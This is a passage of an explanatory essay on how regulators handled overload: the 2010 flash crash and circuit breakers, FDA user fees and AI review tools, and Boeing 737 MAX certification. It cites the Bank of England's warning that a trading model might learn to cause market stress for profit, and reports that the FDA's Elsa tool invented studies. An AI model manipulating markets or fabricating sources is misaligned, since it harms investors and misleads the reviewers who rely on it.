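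With so few buyers left, some sell orders were filled at "stub quotes", absurd prices such as one cent that dealers posted only because the rules required them always to quote something. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed, but an investor who had sold at 50% below the earlier price got no relief because the fall was under the 60% threshold.

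Reconstructing the crash took much longer. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out 12 days after it. The full version followed on 30 September, almost five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

### Did high-frequency traders cause it?

The joint report blamed the combination of the fund's order and the high-frequency traders' response. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that Eric Hunsader, who ran the market data firm Nanex, called the fund's order a red herring. Nanex argued that the fund only offered contracts and waited for buyers, so it could not have pushed the price down. But according to Kirilenko and colleagues, the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of the fund's orders were market orders, which sell at once at the best price available.

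Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade, labelled by account, for the day of the crash and the three days before. They classed 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders and measured, second by second, how their holdings changed with the price. The relationship was the same during the crash as on the earlier days. These traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, but in the 13 minutes before the pause, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more than other long-term investors bought. High-frequency traders could not have absorbed that many without behaving very differently from usual.

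This is good evidence that high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour during the crash, but it does not show that their behaviour was harmless. On normal days, too, they tended to buy in the same second as the price rose and sell as it fell, while slower market makers did the opposite. During the crash, their sale of 2,000 contracts coincided with a further steep drop. Selling as the price falls can make a crash worse when there are few buyers, even if it does little damage when there are plenty.

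The paper and the official report also aren't independent of each other, because some of the paper's authors had worked for the CFTC and the report drew on an early version of their analysis.

In 2015 US prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, of contributing to the crash. They said he had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash, to make other traders think the price would fall. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to this practice, known as "spoofing". Economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed.

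### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Automated trading can also ruin a single firm while the rest of the market keeps working. Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened on 1 August 2012, after the firm updated the software that sent its orders to exchanges:

1. A technician failed to copy the new program to one of eight servers, and nobody checked his work.
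2. The old program on that server included a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software used the same signal to switch on a different function.
3. When orders carrying the signal arrived, the eighth server ran the old function. It no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more.
4. From 212 customer orders, Knight made about four million trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

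Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened at 9:30, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. Managers could see the position growing on a screen, but the screen did not show the limit. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new program from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse.

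A rule the SEC adopted in November 2010 already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, but Knight did not have adequate ones. It paid a $12 million penalty to the SEC, and another trading firm merged with it in 2013. An automatic limit on the firm's total position could have stopped the losses even if nobody understood the fault.

### Rules for stopping the market

The Dow Jones index lost 22.6% of its value in one day in October 1987. In 1988, exchanges first adopted market-wide circuit breakers, which are rules that automatically pause all share trading after a large fall. According to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers*, the rules stopped trading only once before 2020, on 27 October 1997.

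That halt exposed a mistake in the original design, which set the thresholds in points rather than percentages. Under the 1988 rules, the first halt required a fall of 250 points, then about 12% of the Dow's value. By October 1997 the threshold was 350 points, but the Dow had risen so much that this was only about 4.5%. Trading stopped for half an hour. After it resumed, the Dow fell past a second threshold and trading ended early for the day. The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998.

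On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell by just over 9% at its worst, short of the 10% needed for a halt. Regulators therefore lowered the thresholds and added protection for individual shares:

- **The whole market.** Since the revision that regulators approved in 2012, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% it stops for the day.
- **Single shares.** From June 2010, a 10% move within five minutes paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes. In 2013 price bands began to replace this rule. For most large companies, nobody can trade more than 5% above or below the average price of the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

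The bands prevent trades at one cent, but they caused other problems on 24 August 2015. The S&P 500 fell by about 5% soon after opening, not enough for a market-wide halt, but the bands paused trading in individual shares and funds 1,278 times. Many of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares. Trading firms normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. With some of those shares paused, the firms could not tell what the basket was worth, so many stopped trading. One large S&P 500 fund briefly fell by about a quarter. The exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a pause.

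The market-wide rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The times and closing prices come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021):

| Date | Time of the 7% halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

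The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. Its members came from the exchanges, the industry's own regulator and large financial firms, so they were largely judging their own rules. A circuit breaker is meant to make a fall orderly, not to reverse it, and investors had real reasons to sell. The halts did not prevent further losses, and the index closed below the 7% threshold on three of the four days, but it never reached the 13% threshold.

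### Selling before the doors close

The prospect of a halt can also encourage the selling that halts are meant to calm. An investor who has borrowed money to buy shares may sell early if he expects a halt, because he cannot sell while trading is suspended. This incentive grows as the price approaches the threshold that triggers a halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

According to MIT Sloan, "The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers" by Chen and co-authors compares a model market with and without a rule that halts trading when prices reach a threshold. In the model, the rule generally lowers share prices. It also makes them more volatile, and so more likely to reach the threshold.

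China provided the clearest real example of a trading halt that may have sped up selling. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 7 January shares fell by 5% within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7% in about two minutes. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four days of trading. Some of that selling might have happened anyway, but the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two American thresholds, so investors had good reason to sell quickly once the first halt ended.

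The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found no magnet effect in the American trading halts of March 2020. Traders tended to trade less aggressively just before each halt, and selling pressure eased afterwards. But three of those halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, so traders had little time to rush to sell. The effect probably depends on how far apart the thresholds are and how long investors expect to be unable to trade.

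| | Paperwork crisis | Flash crash |
|---|---|---|
| Slow step | Clerks finding, checking and moving certificates | Staff at trading firms checking whether prices were real |
| Growth of the load | Shares traded doubled about every 2.4 years, 1965–68 | Nearly ten times the usual volume within minutes, for firms trading by hand |
| Time to a remedy | About 4 years, from 1967 to early 1971; 5 for over-the-counter shares | Five weeks to the first pauses for single shares; about 3 years to price bands |
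| Cost | Wednesday closures; more than 100 firms; a federal guarantee | Investors cannot trade during a halt and may sell earlier to avoid one |

After 1968 the exchanges began replacing people with machines, which now do almost all the ordinary work of trading and settlement. After 2010 they added pauses of a few minutes to give people time to think when something unusual happens. A computer can decide when to pause trading because a price is a number, whereas deciding whether a video infringes copyright takes judgment. The pauses also work without anyone knowing why prices are falling, but boiler inspectors could do little until engineers had learned why boilers burst.

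### AI and markets that never close

AI is unlikely to overwhelm exchanges as paper certificates did, because clerks no longer have to handle each trade. Regulators worry more about how AI systems will behave together. In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that firms using similar models could take similar positions and all sell at once in a crisis, and that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. A circuit breaker would stop trading in either case, but 15 minutes might not be enough to find out why several firms' models were selling. Investigators took almost five months to explain the 2010 crash, which involved much simpler software.

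American regulators have so far relied mostly on existing rules. In May 2025 staff at the CFTC (2025) reminded futures exchanges and clearing houses of their duties to control volatility. They also discussed trading halts that coincide with critical decisions at a clearing house, which may need a current price to work out how much collateral to demand. The next month the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use AI to guide investors.

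According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the CFTC's staff said in a 2026 advisory that round-the-clock trading suits futures on crypto assets better than futures on farm products. The staff warned that prices are more volatile and easier to manipulate when few people are trading, and asked exchanges to monitor trading in real time during those hours. They also raised the problem of settling trades at off-peak times.

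Crypto markets already trade seven days a week, mostly without market-wide halts. When prices fell sharply on Friday 10 October 2025, exchanges automatically closed about $19 billion of leveraged positions within a day.

Share trading is also expanding into the night. In November 2024 the SEC approved an exchange, 24X, that plans to open 23 hours each weekday. Under the rules the working group reviewed, the 7% and 13% halts can begin only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. Exchanges could extend them to the whole day, but a 15-minute halt at 3 a.m. helps only if brokers, clearing houses and regulators have people on duty who can use it. Overnight trading would also remove the nightly close, which gives firms time to correct their records and test new software before trading resumes.

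## Drug approval: paying for more reviewers and setting deadlines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. When its delays grew, it could not give most of the work to computers, as stock exchanges could with their clerks' work, because its decisions depend on scientific judgment. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviews. In return, the FDA promised to decide most applications by a deadline, and it used the money to hire more reviewers.

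### What a reviewer does

A company tests a new drug on people before it applies for approval. These trials usually take six or seven years, starting with a few volunteers and ending with hundreds or thousands of patients. The FDA's review then goes through several steps:

1. Staff have 60 days to check that the application, which can run to 100,000 pages, is complete enough to review.
2. Doctors on the review team judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Statisticians rerun the company's analyses on the records of individual patients, and chemists check how the company makes the drug.
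3. Inspectors visit factories and some of the clinics that ran the trials.
4. The team sends the company questions and may ask a committee of outside experts for advice.
5. A senior official approves the drug or sends a letter explaining what is wrong. The company can respond with more evidence, which starts another round.

All of these steps depend on people, and some depend on people outside the FDA. Suppose a review takes ten months, with five spent on reading and analysis and five on inspections, meetings and the company's replies. Software that halved the time for reading and analysis would cut the review to seven and a half months. Even an instant decision would take less than a year off a process that lasts about eight years, unless the trials got shorter too.

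### Thirty months for an answer

Before 1962, a company had to show only that its drug was safe, and it could start selling the drug if the FDA did not object in time. Congress tightened the law that year, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Companies also had to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and they could not sell it until the FDA approved it.

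The average time from application to approval rose from about seven months in 1962 to 30 months in 1967, even though the number of new drugs did not grow. Reviewers had much more evidence to read for each drug, and the law also required the FDA to check whether drugs it had approved since 1938 were effective. The FDA delegated the first assessment of more than 3,000 of these products to panels from the National Academy of Sciences.

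Critics soon complained of a "drug lag". The pharmacologist William Wardell showed in the early 1970s that many drugs reached British patients years before American ones. Britain had propranolol, a heart drug, from 1965, but the FDA approved it for angina only in 1973 and for high blood pressure only in 1976. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law.

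These critics' explanation was that officials have more reason to fear approving a harmful drug than delaying a good one. If the FDA approves a harmful drug, the victims appear in newspapers and Congress holds hearings, but nobody can name the patients who would have lived if it had approved a good drug sooner.

But slower approval sometimes protected Americans. Practolol, a drug similar to propranolol, went on sale in Britain in 1970 and damaged some patients' eyes before its maker withdrew it. It was never sold in the United States. Peltzman's figures are also hard to interpret, because the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and fell in other countries too.

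AIDS made the harm from delay much easier to see. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. The FDA had approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in under four months in 1987, so the protesters mainly wanted access to drugs still in trials. The agency let more patients take unapproved drugs, and in 1992 it began approving some drugs on early signs of benefit, such as a rise in immune cells, if the company ran further trials afterwards. But the FDA still took years to decide on most other drug applications.

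### Fees in exchange for deadlines

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992 was a deal between drug companies, the FDA and Congress. Companies paid a fee for each application, starting at $100,000, and annual fees for their products and factories. Congress had to maintain its own funding of the FDA, so that the fees would add to it. The FDA planned to hire about 600 people and accepted targets that rose each year. By 1997, it had to decide 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within six months. Priority applications were those for drugs that might be a large improvement.

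| | Before or early in the programme | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Staff working on drug review | About 1,300 in 1992 | More than 2,000 by 2000 |
| Average time to approval | 33 months in 1991 | 19 months in 2001 |
| Median time to approval, standard drugs | About 27 months in 1993 | About 14 months in 2001 |

The averages come from KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, and the medians come from a 2002 Government Accountability Office review. Both later figures exceed the deadline because it applies to each round of review, and an application can go through several.

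More staff probably explain most of the improvement. In 2003 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three co-authors found that approval times fell as staff numbers rose, and that it made little difference whether taxpayers or companies paid the salaries.

The fees resemble the ones that corrupted steamboat inspection in 1838, and Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) recounts critics' warnings that the FDA would become too dependent on the companies. But unlike a steamboat owner, who could choose a lenient inspector, a drug company can't take its application to another office, and it pays the same fee whether or not the drug is approved. The companies' influence comes from negotiating the deadlines every five years. In 1997, Congress and the companies got the standard deadline cut to ten months. The FDA also could not at first spend the fees on monitoring drugs after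 approval, so for years it had far more new money for approving drugs than for finding out which ones were dangerous.

The remedy came 25 years after approval times reached 30 months, and the FDA took about five more years to meet the full targets. Because each application brings in a fee, the agency's budget can grow with its workload, as a boiler insurer's did. By 2026 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million.

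### Drugs approved just before the deadline

No law punishes the FDA for missing a deadline, but managers who miss too many can expect trouble when the fees come up for renewal. Carpenter, the medical student Evan James Zucker and the professor of medicine Jerry Avorn suspected that reviewers were rushing to finish on time. For a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, they collected approval times for new drugs going back to 1950.

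After 1992, approvals began to cluster in the last two months before the deadline, and when Congress moved the deadline, the cluster moved too. The three then compared drugs approved in those two months with drugs approved at other times:

| Later problem | Odds compared with other drugs | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's strongest | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
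| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of the deadline drugs would have been withdrawn. The range is wide, from about 3% to 36%, because companies rarely withdraw a drug for safety reasons.

FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the association was not significant in the agency's own records. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the data and reported that the main result held. In 2012 Carpenter and three other colleagues published a larger analysis and again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline. They also looked at the FDA's outside committees and concluded that deadlines may cut short the last stage of discussion, when reviewers work out how to warn doctors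 about risks.

The difficulty of the applications alone doesn't easily explain why problems were concentrated among drugs approved just before the deadline. Approval dates were not assigned at random, so difficult cases might take longer to review and cause more problems later. But the most difficult applications often miss the deadline or go to another round of review, and those drugs were in the comparison group.

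Tomas Philipson and three co-authors (2008) asked instead whether faster access had done more good than harm overall. They used drug sales to estimate that patients and companies gained $14 billion to $31 billion because drugs arrived sooner. At $100,000 per year of life, they converted this to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They estimated the harm by blaming PDUFA for all the deaths caused by drugs that companies submitted in its first ten years and later withdrew for safety reasons. These deaths amounted to at most 56,000 lost life-years.

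That is good evidence of a net benefit. But sales are a poor guide to health gains when insurers pay for drugs and doctors choose them, and the harm figure leaves out dangerous drugs that stayed on the market with new warnings. The two studies are compatible, because patients can gain a great deal from shorter reviews while some are harmed when staff rush as the deadline nears. In 2012 the FDA and the companies agreed to start the review period for new compounds after the 60-day completeness check, which gave reviewers two more months.

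### AI and two-month reviews

On 2 June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, an AI assistant that can summarise and search documents. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said it was already speeding up scientific reviews, according to Regulatory Focus, a trade publication. Use seems to have spread quickly. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told Congress that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

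Reviewers' accounts from the first weeks were more mixed. In *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025), some said Elsa was accurate and helpful, and others said it made mistakes. Three employees told CNN that it had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. One said anything a reviewer had no time to double-check was unreliable. The FDA has since released better versions, so these complaints may be out of date. Neither the officials nor the critics compared how long reviews took, or how many errors they contained, with and without Elsa. BioSpace's *FDA's AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality* could not establish whether the FDA had an effective way to measure Elsa's accuracy.

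As a safeguard, FDA staff verify what Elsa produces, which they can do only at human speed. This check may also become less reliable as they use Elsa more. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that people who work with highly automated systems gradually become worse at noticing errors, especially when questioning the system takes extra time, as it does for a reviewer with a deadline next week.

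In June 2025 Makary also announced vouchers that would cut the review of selected drugs from 10–12 months to one or two, as McGovern (2026) explains in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. To qualify, a drug had to serve a national priority such as treating an unmet medical need, lowering prices or moving manufacturing to the United States. Companies submitted parts of the application early, and a council of senior officials discussed each drug with the reviewers.

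By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that opposes the programme, calculated that the first seven approvals came an average of 102 days after the FDA announced the voucher (CSPI (2026)), but the individual figures ranged from 3 days to 189. Three days is too short to review a cancer drug, so the FDA must have started on that one before the announcement. Other companies may have completed their applications only after getting a voucher. The average therefore doesn't show whether the reviews took the promised one to two months.

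Putting some drugs first also takes reviewers away from others. CSPI cites news reports that the FDA's dermatology division had to work only on one voucher drug and still asked for more time. The programme had political problems too. Ten of the 22 drugs belonged to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House, and one company asked to leave the programme after a political appointee became involved in its review. The American Action Forum, a think tank, reports warnings that very short reviews could turn drug regulation into a series of one-off deals.

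Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme, but the health department denies this. According to McGovern's summary of the Reuters report, career scientists have taken back control of the timetable for the nine drugs still under review.

The FDA has lost much of the staff that user fees were meant to pay for. In 2025 the government cut about 3,500 jobs at the agency. It said it would spare reviewers, but many employees also left voluntarily or retired early. More than 1,000 jobs were open in November 2026 (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*), and by 1 December the agency was again under an acting commissioner (Gardner 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). Because the agency had fewer people, new software and changing priorities all at once, nobody could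 tell from overall approval times what AI had contributed.

### Better agencies or busier ones

Two scholars disagreed in 2026 about whether AI would improve government agencies in general. Nicholas Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins, is the more hopeful. Caputo (2026), *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, starts from a problem he dates to 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate railways. Agencies need experts to govern complicated technology, but judges, legislators and the public struggle to understand what the experts decide. Courts have usually responded by requiring more records and written reasons, which make each decision easier to check but together make government slow and even harder to follow. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change a single number in its limit on fine-particle pollution and had to process 700,000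 public comments.

Caputo argues that earlier technology left people to read all this material, whereas AI can read it for them. An agency could use AI to handle claims and comments. A judge or a member of Congress could use it to find the assumptions a decision rests on and test them. He proposes three legal changes to make this safe:

- An agency would keep a file on each AI system it uses, recording the system's purpose, test results and versions.
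- If an update changed the system enough to amend the rule it applies, the agency would have to go through a formal procedure first.
- Courts would defer to an agency that had audited its AI against set standards, instead of deferring to its expertise. One audit could cover thousands of decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, a reply to a related essay by Caputo, the economist James Broughel (2026) objects that Caputo describes how agencies produce decisions but ignores what officials want. If officials choose a policy first and justify it afterwards, their published reasons may not be the ones they acted on, and AI will help them write a more convincing justification for the same policy.

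AI could also leave agencies with less useful information. American agencies must invite comments on a proposed rule and answer the significant ones. In a government survey of 52 agency offices, almost all said comments had changed at least some of their rules. A detailed comment used to take a lot of work to write, so it showed that the sender had something at stake and probably knew the subject. Once AI can write one with almost no effort, officials can no longer tell which comments are informed and may discount them all. People who know the subject then have less reason to write. Broughel compares this to the market for used cars, where buyers who cannot recognise a good car won't pay for one, and owners of good cars stop selling. He wants agencies to answer for their results before they get more capacity.

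Caputo accepts that agencies might use AI for show and that the law probably has to change. But he argues that Congress, courts and the public could also use AI to examine agencies directly, which would give officials a reason to use it well.

The history of drug approval gives each of them some support. User fees shortened reviews mainly by paying for more staff, so capacity was the constraint, as Caputo assumes. But the deadlines also gave managers a new goal, and decisions bunched just before the deadline. The vouchers show that speed can serve political aims as easily as medical ones. Broughel's argument about comments applies less to drugs, because FDA statisticians can check patients' records themselves and don't have to judge a company by how well it writes.

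Later safety problems would be the most direct evidence of whether AI improves reviews, but counting enough of them would take too long. The Government Accountability Office found that companies had withdrawn about 3% of new drugs approved in the eight years before PDUFA and about 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. If AI doubled the rate from 3% to 6%, a study would need about 750 drugs reviewed with AI and 750 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At 50 new drugs a year, that would take 30 years.

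The FDA could use old applications to learn more, within a few months, about how AI affects reviews. It could plant errors in them, assign them at random to teams with and without AI, and count the hours each team spent and the errors it found. If teams with AI worked faster but missed more errors, reviewers would be relying on AI too heavily. The FDA could repeat the test whenever it installed a new model.

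This would not answer Broughel, since officials might ignore the findings of a better review. To test his argument, researchers could compare the costs and benefits that agencies predict for their rules with the actual results. If AI-assisted rules came with longer justifications but no more accurate predictions, he would be right. Caputo's reply needs evidence from outside the agencies, such as cases where judges or legislators used AI to find mistakes and agencies then changed their decisions.

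## The Boeing 737 MAX: letting the manufacturer certify its own aircraft

The FDA used company fees to hire more reviewers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every new aircraft design before American airlines can fly it, instead delegated much of that work to the manufacturers' own employees. For the Boeing 737 MAX, it eventually delegated 79 of the 91 certification tasks to Boeing's staff. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017, and by March 2019 two of them had crashed, killing 346 people.

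### Why the FAA delegates

A manufacturer runs tests and calculations to show that a design meets the safety rules, and someone then has to check this evidence and decide whether it does. The law lets the FAA delegate the checking to qualified people outside the agency, called designees. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that the FAA has done this for more than 50 years and that regulators in other countries do it too. The FAA has never had enough staff to check everything, and the people who best understand a new engine or flight computer usually work for the company that designed it.

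The FAA used to appoint each designee itself. Under a 2005 rule that took full effect in 2009, it now authorises a company to run a unit of designees.

| | Individual designees | Company units |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the engineer | The FAA | The company, with little FAA involvement |
| Who supervises the work | A contact at the FAA | Company managers |
| Who hears about a problem first | FAA engineers | Company advisers, who pass information to the FAA |
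| Who pays | An employer or client | The company |

The new arrangement was meant to free FAA engineers from routine questions so they could concentrate on new and risky features. By 2018, four American manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

Designees depended for their income on the people they checked, as boiler inspectors paid by owners had under the 1838 Act. The older designee system had the same conflict of interest, but a designee who let the FAA down could lose the appointment. An engineer who had worked at Boeing under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that this check had disappeared under the newer one.

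The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff for 1,500 designees. Of the staff, 24 were engineers, six of them senior. If the engineers had only supervised designees, each designee would have received about 29 hours of attention a year. But the engineers also had to review the designs that the FAA had not delegated to Boeing.

### What the software did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. When the nose was already pointing steeply up, the engines tended to push it up further and made the controls feel too light. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which worked as follows:

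1. A sensor on the side of the aircraft measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air.
2. If the angle was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. Pilots could interrupt it with a switch on the control column. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS started again.

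The first version of MCAS activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, as in sharp turns at high speed, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test flights showed a similar problem at low speed, Boeing dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser could tilt just under five degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations could move it almost all the way.

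The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Whether this was acceptable depended on how dangerous a false activation would be. Under FAA guidance, a failure with "major" effects may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, but one with "catastrophic" effects may happen no more than once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing classed a false activation in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In 2012, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

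### What the FAA knew

In 2013 a Boeing designee approved a plan to describe MCAS to people outside the company as part of an existing system. Boeing feared that calling MCAS a new function would bring closer scrutiny and more pilot training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required training in simulators.

That year the FAA delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. At first it had kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own engineers, but it later gave those to Boeing's designees too.

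Boeing did not send the FAA any certification documents describing the more powerful version of MCAS, the plane's flight-control software. According to a 2020 timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general, FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training said they did not. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury acquitted him.

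The FAA itself approved the training, the manual and the aircraft as a whole, but Boeing's designees approved much of the safety analysis those decisions depended on.

### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit realised what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. Afterwards the captain reported several warnings but did not mention this step. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

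The FAA sent pilots instructions for dealing with such a failure, without naming MCAS. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 another sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times in six minutes, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

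Other countries normally rely heavily on the FAA's judgment of American aircraft. But China grounded the MAX within a day of the second crash and European regulators followed, while the FAA waited until 13 March. US airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again for more than 20 months. The FAA broke here, because it failed to catch a fatal design fault and other regulators then grounded the plane without waiting for it.

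### If delegation is dangerous, why was flying so safe?

Delegation had grown for decades while flying became much safer. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and his co-author Jan Reig Torra calculated how many times passengers boarded a commercial flight, worldwide, for each one killed:

| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
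| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

US airlines had one passenger death in about 90 million flights from 2010 to 2018, so not every form of delegation is dangerous.

But these averages are a poor test of the company units. Most aircraft in service before 2018 had designs that the FAA approved under the older system. The risk fell even in 2018–22, which includes both MAX crashes, because the MAX made up so little of the world's traffic. By March 2019 it had made very roughly half a million flights. At about 0.2 fatal crashes per million flights, a typical rate for large jets at the time, the chance of two or more fatal crashes would have been about one in 200.

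Boeing developed two important aircraft under the new system, the 787 and the MAX, and the FAA grounded both, the 787 after its batteries caught fire in 2013. Before the 787, the FAA had not grounded an entire airliner model since 1979. Two aircraft are too few to prove that company units caused the problem. The committee accepts that the units do not explain every fault, and it investigated only Boeing's. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, noted that the FAA had initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, which did not seem common at other companies.

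Investigators described three problems that could explain what was different at Boeing.

**Pressure on designees.** In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the designees who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA already knew about the conflict of interest. In a 2015 settlement covering 13 enforcement investigations, Boeing agreed at the FAA's insistence that the two people in charge of the unit would not advocate for the company.

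Information about the aircraft was fragmented. The committee found that designees raised important concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them to the FAA, partly because no rule required them to. The international panel found that Boeing's procedures kept designees from speaking freely with FAA engineers. Even Boeing's chief engineer on the project approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

**The FAA had too little expertise.** Its Boeing office had two technical staff for each aircraft programme, some of them new. In 2015 the inspector general found that the agency had no good way to work out how many people it needed, and that its checks often caught paperwork errors rather than dangerous faults. In a later survey, one employee compared meetings with Boeing to taking "Nerf weapons" to a knife fight. Only a quarter of the FAA's safety staff answered that survey, so the unhappiest may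 be overrepresented.

Fragmented information is the most direct explanation, since a reviewer who knew about the single sensor, the greater power and the slow pilot response would have had good reason to reject the design. The other two problems made it harder to put those facts together, so sending every document to the same 24 engineers would not have been enough. Engineers with more time could have asked about changes, and designees with less to fear could have reported them without being asked.

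The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report and blamed regulatory capture. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The best evidence of capture is that senior FAA managers overruled their experts in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's protection against lightning.

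However, the system could have failed even without regulatory capture. The DOT Office of Inspector General finished an audit in February 2021, which its *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* summarises. AVweb reports that the audit found Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that this had still led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. FAA guidance did not properly cover new technology in an old design, and the MAX was the twelfth variation on an aircraft from 1967.

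### Taking powers back and returning them

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the members of large manufacturers' certification units and assign them advisers from its own staff. Companies must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without the pilot's command. Managers who interfere with unit members can face penalties. Before the FAA delegates a decision on a critical design feature, it must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

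The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 addressed the failures on the MAX quite precisely, but it did not immediately produce experienced engineers. Two months later, the Department of Transportation's inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. The inspector general's office still considered it unclear whether the FAA could spot the next serious risk at Boeing. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that the Boeing employees who do certification work for the FAA could still face retaliation.

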